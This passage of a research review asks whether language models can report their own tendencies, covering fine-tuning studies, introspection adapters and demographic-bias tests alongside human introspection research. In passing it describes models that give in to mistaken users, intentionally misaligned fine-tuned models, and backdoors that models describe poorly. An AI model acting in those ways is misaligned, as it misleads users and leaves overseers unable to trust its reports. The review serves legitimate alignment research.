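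The larger models were not detectably better at describing themselves. On the four evaluations suited to the comparison, the correlation for their self-descriptions was 0.02 higher than for the smaller models, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement is still possible. Across all twelve entries, models with higher exam scores also tended to describe themselves more accurately, though the trend was not statistically significant. Stronger models have come out since, so it is still unclear whether scale helps.

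### Training a model on its own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models about themselves. They measured how four models answered yes-or-no questions in 151 categories, then fine-tuned each on its own results. Each training example showed the model several questions and asked how many of 100 similar questions it would answer with "yes".

The target was each model's yes-bias, meaning how much more readily it affirms a behavior when that requires saying "yes" than when it requires saying "no". All four models became better at predicting this bias in new categories. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the correlation rose from −0.17 to about 0.72.

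But the training also changed the bias, by an average of 0.27 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 in Gemma 4 31B. A model trained on a record of its behavior may therefore describe how it behaved before the training. Another round of training on new measurements could change the behavior again, so it might take several rounds for the description to match the behavior.

The training also made some models more typical, which is easy to mistake for self-knowledge. On demographic bias, the correlation between Gemma's self-description and its behavior rose by 0.41. But the average behavior of other models also predicted Gemma's behavior better, by 0.12, and that prediction doesn't use Gemma's self-description. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as a gain specific to Gemma. The method brought no consistent gain on sycophancy or exam accuracy.

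Blandfort and Pawar used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues. It raised Llama's accuracy at predicting properties of single answers from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's from 34.2 to 70.2 percent. The correlation between the models' descriptions of their rates and their actual rates rose only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.19 for Llama and from 0.13 to 0.20 for Qwen.

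Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they call an interpretation and have not tested. In symbols, a model's rate of some behavior over n situations is

R = (1/n) Σᵢ p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is its probability of showing the behavior in situation xᵢ. When the model processes situation xᵢ, its activations contain information about what it is going to do there. Training can teach it to report that information. No single computation contains R, though, because the model never runs through all the situations and adds them up. The rate follows from the weights, but nothing represents it. Training can then only teach the model to associate a type of question with a number, and that association won't carry over to other behaviors.

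They propose several tests. One is to compare the overall rate the model gives when shown all the items at once with the average of its replies when asked about each item separately. If adding up is the hard part, the average should be more accurate. Another is to look for the model's own rates in its activations, which would show whether the information is missing or present but unreported.

### Side effects in public fine-tuned models

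The side effects of ordinary fine-tuning fall between planned quirks and the products of large-scale training. In August 2026, Yoshida and colleagues studied these side effects in their collection of 213 public models fine-tuned from Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B. They trained introspection adapters to report whether fine-tuning had made a model safer, riskier or neither in a given category. For testing, they set aside some models and four of the 13 categories, including copyright and political persuasion.

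They also designed an adapter that receives more information. At each layer, it takes the original model's output h and the change Δh that fine-tuning makes to it as separate inputs, and computes

u = B[A₁h ; A₂Δh],

where A₁, A₂ and B are trained matrices, the semicolon joins two vectors end to end, and a normalization step is left out. The layer then outputs h + u. An ordinary introspection adapter never gets Δh as a separate input.

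The table shows what percentage of the time each method chose the correct answer out of three for models it had not seen. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations.

| Method | Familiar categories, Qwen | Familiar categories, Gemma | New categories, Qwen | New categories, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always the commonest training answer | 64.6 | 53.7 | 48.4 | 51.0 |
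| Asking the model directly | 12.9 | 29.4 | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Probe | 66.4 | 50.9 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Ordinary adapter | 71.6 | 52.7 | 47.0 | 43.6 |
| Adapter that also sees the change | 72.6 | 60.6 | 56.3 | 51.9 |

Models asked directly did worse than random guessing, probably because they gave much the same answer regardless of what had happened to them. The adapters did far better. But in new categories, the ordinary adapter scored lower than a rule that ignores the model, and the improved adapter clearly beat it only on Qwen. On a score that gives the three answers equal weight, both adapters beat the rule.

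Since the probe often rivaled the adapters, Yoshida and colleagues accept that these results alone don't show a practical advantage for self-report. Unlike a probe, an adapter can also write a description. In a second test, the models wrote reports of how their behavior had changed, and an AI judge compared these with reports based on the models' actual answers before and after fine-tuning. Both adapters improved the models' reports for both model families, in every combination of new and familiar models and categories.

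The direct question was hard because it asked how the model had changed, and a fine-tuned model has no copy of its original to compare itself with. Vaugrante and colleagues instead asked their misaligned GPT-4.1 models to rate their present state, and those ratings did change. The improved adapter avoids this problem by supplying the change itself, Δh. This can't be done for a tendency that arose in pretraining, because no earlier version of the model exists from which to calculate Δh. The closest test so far comes from Shenoy and colleagues, whose adapters occasionally reported quirks that were already in the starting model.

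### Biases and preferences

Social bias is a tendency that developers try to remove rather than implant. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 standard bias tests. When ambiguous questions invited a stereotyped answer, it correctly replied that it lacked information 98 percent of the time.

They then adapted a psychological test of association. The model receives two names, such as Julia and Ben, and assigns one of them to each word on a list. The bias score is the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype plus the share of Ben's that do, minus 1. If 3 of Julia's 7 words concern weddings and 6 of Ben's 7 concern the office, the score is 3/7 + 6/7 − 1, or about 0.29. A score of 0 means no bias, and 1 means every word was assigned according to the stereotype. In one example with the words "black" and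 "white", GPT-4 assigned all eight negative words to "black" and all eight positive ones to "white".

The eight models in the study, all from 2024 or earlier, showed bias of this kind on 19 of 21 stereotypes. They also made biased choices between people. For example, GPT-4 tended to recommend the white candidate for an executive job and the Black candidate for a secretarial one.

Bai and colleagues compared two kinds of behavior and did not ask the models to describe themselves, although people often cite such results as evidence that models deny biases they have. A model that declines to endorse a stereotype has learned how to respond to an obvious test. This doesn't show whether it would also deny favoring white candidates for executive jobs.

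Stated preferences, by contrast, sometimes predict behavior very well. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models which entity they preferred in every pairing of 72 entities and, in separate conversations, which of two entities a user should donate to. The rankings from the two questions had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give donation advice about entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

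The link between preferences and behavior was weaker in tasks that depended less on choosing. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers on a reading test would win money for an entity. Two models were slightly more accurate when they liked the entity, two showed no relationship, and one showed signs of the opposite effect. On longer tasks with tools, preferences made no detectable difference.

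This pattern fits the distinction between giving one answer and estimating a rate. A model makes nearly the same comparison when it says which of two charities it prefers as when it recommends one of them, and it can do so on the spot without knowing how it behaves in general. The study also lacks the control that mattered most to Blandfort and Pawar, a test of whether another model's stated preferences predict the advice just as well. They might, since the essay *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports that preferences are similar across models.

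The same essay shows how repeated choices can expose tendencies that presumably nobody trained in. The models valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more than people from Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims much more than Christians. Researchers inferred these rankings from many small choices, so the models never had to describe them.

Consistent choices of this kind do not necessarily carry over into other behavior. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices in four subject areas. The rankings predicted new choices with 94 percent accuracy on average, but the paper reports a gap between these preferences and what the models do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used the preferences models stated when asked directly to predict how they would play the last round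 of economic games, where they have no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would end up with.

### Concentration, describability or candor

Ordinary models might describe their tendencies badly because the tendencies come from scattered training data, because they are hard to put into words, or because the models could report them but don't.

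Reluctance to admit faults clearly lowers the models' estimates and makes a denial weak evidence, but it does not explain why the models failed to identify the conditions in which they misbehave most. General questions and anonymous lists reduce the need for an admission, yet neither revealed anything specific to the model. On demographic bias, the word "you" didn't make the estimates more flattering, and there was plenty of individual variation to report, but the models' self-descriptions were still useless. Fine-tuned models, meanwhile, readily say that their code is insecure, even though this is unflattering.

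How hard a tendency is to put into words is more difficult to assess, because the two lines of research set different tasks. A model with a quirk usually passes if it identifies the behavior. Blandfort and Pawar named the behavior in their questions and asked how its rate varied between conditions. A model that said "I sometimes give in to users" would be right but score zero. Models with quirks also do badly on finer questions, as Weckauff and colleagues found when they asked harmful models to predict how harmful their next reply would be. Some of the contrast between quirks and ordinary tendencies may therefore come from the different questions. Researchers also choose quirks that fit into a sentence, which adds to the contrast.

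The best counterexample is the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues. Five random preference weights are no easier to name than a pattern of sycophancy, but GPT-4o could report them with some accuracy after fine-tuning. Concentrated training can evidently make a pattern reportable even if it has no name. However, it also helped that the weights were the same in every choice a given character made.

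Uniformity across cases may matter more than concentration itself. If a model writes insecure code in nearly every program, p(xᵢ) is almost the same for every i, so the model can estimate R well from any single term of the sum. But if it gives in to users on history and not on chemistry, it can't infer much about its overall rate from one case. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore make a quirk easy to describe because it usually makes the behavior uniform. This would also explain why models describe backdoors so poorly, even though the training data for a backdoor are highly concentrated. This account is a conjecture, since it extends an explanation that Blandfort and Pawar have not yet tested.

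An experiment could separate the effect of a tendency's uniformity from the effect of concentrated training. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a model to give in to mistaken users on every academic subject, and another to give in on a randomly chosen half of the subjects and stand firm on the rest, using the same number of examples. They would then ask both copies how often they give in on each subject, and how often AI assistants in general do. Because the half is chosen at random, the second copy could not work out its own pattern from how other models behave. If it could still say which subjects it gives in on, concentrated training would be enough to make even an uneven tendency describable. If it followed the pattern closely but described itself no better than an ordinary model, concentrated training alone would not explain why quirks are easy to describe.

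## What people can report about their habits and biases

Most people can readily explain why they did something. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether such explanations contain anything that a stranger could not have supplied. Blandfort and Pawar used a similar control on models, comparing their answers about themselves with their answers about AI agents in general.

### Explanations that a stranger could give

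*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews earlier experiments on how well people identify the causes of their behavior and adds several new ones. In one of the new experiments, the researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passersby which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

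In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the answers they hinted at, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 percent. Nearly all the students could recall nearly all the pairs, but they hardly ever gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it.

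People also credited causes that had no effect. Students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported. Yet 86 percent of those who had read the description said it increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted that it would have.

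Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their behavior by judging which causes are plausible, using theories they share with others in their culture. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people may only have considered why people generally enjoy parties, then checked that no enemies were there. Such an explanation is right only if the real cause happens to be plausible.

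The 1977 paper describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this idea. Women read the file of an applicant for a counseling job. The researchers varied five facts: whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent grades, had spilled a cup of coffee or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each rating. Observers who had not seen the file said how such facts would influence their own ratings. The table shows how closely the readers' average explanations followed the actual effects and the observers' average guesses.

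| Quality rated | Correlation with the actual effects | Correlation with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much the reader liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about intelligence, presumably because everyone knows that good grades suggest it. But the observers were right too, with a correlation of 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report counts as awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of an observer who has a general description of the situation. This is close to the standard Song and colleagues later set for introspection in AI.

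### Objections to the 1977 experiments

Some participants may have been less mistaken than they seem. If 10 percent of students name Tide without seeing the word pair and 20 percent name it after seeing the pair, about half of those who named it after seeing the pair would have done so anyway, and they were right not to credit the pair. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that other causes may often have mattered more than the one they manipulated, and that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

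Each correlation in the table also rests on only five facts, and averaging the explanations removes whatever was particular to one reader. Suppose half the readers warm to attractive applicants, the other half resent them, and every reader knows which group she belongs to. The average effect and the average reported effect would both be near zero, so the experiment would not detect the readers' self-knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson allow that people may know about reactions peculiar to them. For example, a man who hates having strangers slap him on the back could explain his annoyance better than an observer could. They think such cases are rare, but their experiments did not measure how often they occur.

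Readers have also applied Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion too broadly. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out that Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports about why they feel or do something, not about what they feel or do. They accepted that people know their own sensations, emotions and plans better than observers do.

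The experiments also did not show that people can never observe their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson note that people might do better with coaching, or if an experimenter interrupted the process while it was happening. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* considers training introspection, but warns that a trained person might only have become better at inference. One safeguard it proposes is attention training unrelated to the mental process being studied. For example, a mindfulness course is unlikely to teach people a new theory about how they choose stockings.

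### Learning a rule without being able to state it

People can also learn a pattern of behavior without knowing that they have. In a classic procedure that Nisbett and Wilson describe, a participant says whatever words come to mind, and the experimenter responds with "good" or "uh-huh" to one kind of word, such as plural nouns. The participant then typically says more of them. Early researchers reported that participants did not notice the connection. Later researchers questioned participants more thoroughly and insisted that everyone who had learned the pattern was aware of it.

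Nisbett and Wilson find this unsurprising, because the experimenter's "good" was practically the only thing that happened in the room. Persistent questions might also have suggested the answer. In 1969, Rosenfeld and Baer disguised the connection by making each participant believe that he was the experimenter. The supposed subject was working for the researchers and reinforced one of the participant's responses. The participants' behavior changed, but they reported no awareness of the connection, even under extensive questioning.

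That result fits the view that people report a cause when it is noticeable and plausible. Many participants in the undisguised version could say what had happened, though perhaps only after prompting, so the result does not show that learning from examples always goes unnoticed.

### What people know about their habits

In psychology, a habit is an association between a context and a response that forms through repetition and reward. Someone who makes coffee every morning may start making it when they enter the kitchen, whether or not they're tired. Researchers often measure habits with questionnaires such as the Self-Report Habit Index, which asks people how much they agree that they do something frequently, automatically or without thinking. A coffee drinker can answer by remembering past mornings, so a high score shows that they have noticed a routine, but not that they know what prompted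 it on a given morning.

Mazar and Wood (2022), in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, tested whether people recognize habit as a cause of their behavior. They ran an online experiment on helping with 809 adults and repeatedly surveyed 112 American college students about their coffee drinking in daily life. Habit strength predicted behavior at least as well as inner states such as mood did, but participants' explanations emphasized the inner states.

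Mazar and Wood found the same error when they rewarded accurate answers and when participants explained what other people did. A shared theory that people act on their feelings accounts for mistakes about both oneself and others, much as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. A dislike of admitting to one's own mindless behavior can't explain the mistakes about others.

The size of the error depends on how much goals explain habitual behavior, which is disputed. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on other work by Wood and colleagues, argues that they dismissed goals too easily as an explanation. If a daily coffee drinker still drinks coffee to wake up, the explanation "I was tired" is at least partly correct, even if the routine predicts the behavior better.

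### Predicting one's own implicit bias

Social biases allow a more exact comparison because researchers can score each person's prediction against that person's behavior. The usual measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), in which people quickly sort words and pictures using two keys. If someone sorts faster when pictures of one group share a key with pleasant words than when pictures of the other group do, their score favors the first group. Many psychologists took such scores to reflect unconscious attitudes.

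In 2014, Adam Hahn and colleagues asked people to predict their results before taking five of these tests, each about a different pair of social groups. For each person, they correlated the five predictions with the five scores. A high correlation means that the person could predict which tests would show stronger or weaker bias. Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn later combined 17 exact replications in *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited* and found a corrected correlation of 0.56 overall, 0.61 in laboratories but only 0.37 online. Hahn ran or closely supervised all 17, so an independent replication would be useful.

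This measure has a drawback that Nisbett and Wilson would have recognized. Let a person's score on test j be

sⱼ = mⱼ + dⱼ,

where mⱼ is the average score in the population and dⱼ is the person's difference from it. If most people show a stronger bias on some tests than on others, anyone who knows the general pattern can predict mⱼ and get a positive correlation without knowing anything about dⱼ.

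Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, therefore compared participants' predictions of their own scores on five tests of gender stereotypes with other sources. Shared knowledge accounted for part of the accuracy, but a person's own predictions were significantly better than those of a randomly chosen participant, and better than the typical pattern of scores, so participants did know something about dⱼ.

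In *Awareness and Calibration*, Goedderz and Hahn (2024) used food instead, because tastes in food vary more from person to person than social biases do. People predicted the pattern of their food scores about as accurately as the pattern of their social biases. If they had relied mainly on common knowledge, their predictions should have been less accurate for food.

### Personal knowledge that is not introspection

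People can still be accurate about themselves by inference. A person who knows that she likes chocolate more than broccoli can guess which way the test will come out without sensing any automatic reaction. Strangers would guess less well because they don't know her tastes. Her better prediction therefore shows that she has personal information, but not that she got it from the process the test measures.

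In 2023, Morris and Kurdi published large-scale studies of how people make these predictions. They then worked with Melnikoff to try to separate the two sources. *Awareness of implicit evaluations reexamined*, which has since appeared as *Unconscious mental content in implicit evaluation* (2026), reports their eight experiments with 6,794 participants. They gave participants new likes and dislikes, so that nobody could draw on years of familiarity with the targets. They also pushed participants' stated, or explicit, evaluations in the opposite direction to the implicit ones that the tests measured.

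On average, people's predictions followed their explicit evaluations. The experiment had a standardized effect of 0.59 on explicit evaluations and 0.22, in the opposite direction, on implicit ones. Predictions shifted by 0.37 in the same direction as the explicit evaluations. If people could sense their implicit evaluations, their predictions should have followed those instead.

Individual results also showed that predictions were accurate mostly when a person's stated opinion would have given the right answer anyway. The standardized association between predictions and implicit evaluations was 0.35 among people whose implicit and explicit evaluations pointed the same way and 0.06 among those whose evaluations conflicted. The association across all participants was 0.30, which might look like modest self-knowledge on its own.

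These experiments show that people can predict implicit evaluations without introspecting, and that they predict badly when their inferences are wrong. The experiments are weaker evidence about lifelong biases, because the participants had only just acquired their evaluations, while someone who has felt uneasy around a certain group for twenty years has had many chances to notice it. Still, an advocate of introspection now has to show that people can predict an old bias that conflicts with their stated opinions.

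In an earlier paper, *The associations in our heads belong to us*, Nosek and Hansen report seven studies with 107,709 participants. People's knowledge of their culture's attitudes was related to their IAT scores, but their own explicit attitudes accounted for the relationship. Nosek and Hansen suggest that people cannot introspect on the associations they form through experience in a culture.

### Calling a bias mild

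People who can rank their biases may still misjudge how strong those biases are. Goedderz and Hahn found that participants tended to call a social bias "mild" when they would have called a food preference of the same measured size "moderate" or "strong". This may be partly because people are reluctant to describe themselves in harsh words.

People also need a standard of comparison to label their reactions. Goedderz (2023) distinguishes sensing a reaction from labeling it according to the conventions of a reference group. If everyone in a town distrusts the neighboring town, a resident may notice her distrust and honestly call it normal, while a newcomer would see the same reaction as a strong bias. To recognize the bias, the resident would need information about other people, which she can't get by looking inward.

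What people can report also depends on how researchers ask. In six studies in *Facing one's implicit biases*, Hahn and Gawronski had people look at pictures of members of minority groups and predict how they would respond to the pictures on later tests. Making these predictions brought people's stated preferences closer to their implicit ones and made them more willing to acknowledge racial bias. The pictures may have led them to notice reactions that a general question about prejudice would not have brought to mind. Either account could explain this, since people could treat a reaction they noticed as direct evidence of the bias or use it to make a better inference.

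### How far the comparison with language models goes

Researchers who study language models have mostly borrowed psychologists' methods, such as the association test that Bai and colleagues adapted, and have not tested people and models on the same task. One of Nisbett and Wilson's main worries was that experts who describe how they weigh evidence might be repeating what they were taught, as a stockbroker might recite weights from a textbook. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this problem because the weights GPT-4o reported were random, so nobody could have taught it those weights.

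The research on people suggests why a distinctive habit might be easier to report than a common bias. A man who hums whenever he reads will hear about it from his colleagues, and he can see that they don't hum. A bias he shares with them doesn't stand out in this way, so he may never notice it. He may still describe it correctly because he knows what people like him are like, but a colleague could describe it just as well. The generic self-descriptions that Blandfort and Pawar collected from ordinary models resemble that kind of description.

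But a model can't necessarily report a tendency just because it is distinctive, as Blandfort and Pawar's results on demographic bias showed. A model has no colleagues to point out how it differs from other models, and it normally doesn't have access to their answers to the same questions.

Nisbett and Wilson asked people to name causes, while Betley and colleagues mainly asked models to name behaviors. People's failure to name causes therefore does not imply that a model should fail to call its code insecure. A closer human equivalent is a habit questionnaire, which people often answer from memory.

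People and language models differ most clearly in memory. People learn about their habits partly by watching themselves, and a man who hates being slapped on the back remembers earlier slaps. A language model usually keeps no record of its past conversations, and its weights normally stay fixed during use. Supervised fine-tuning on ready-made responses also gives it no past choices of its own to recall. Developers can give a model a log of its behavior, but in Blandfort and Pawar's tests, an outsider reading the same log learned at least as much from it.

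A person who says "I take too many risks" could be remembering a lost bet. A model that calls itself "bold" after fine-tuning on gambles has no such memory, so the accuracy of its description must come from how training changed its weights.
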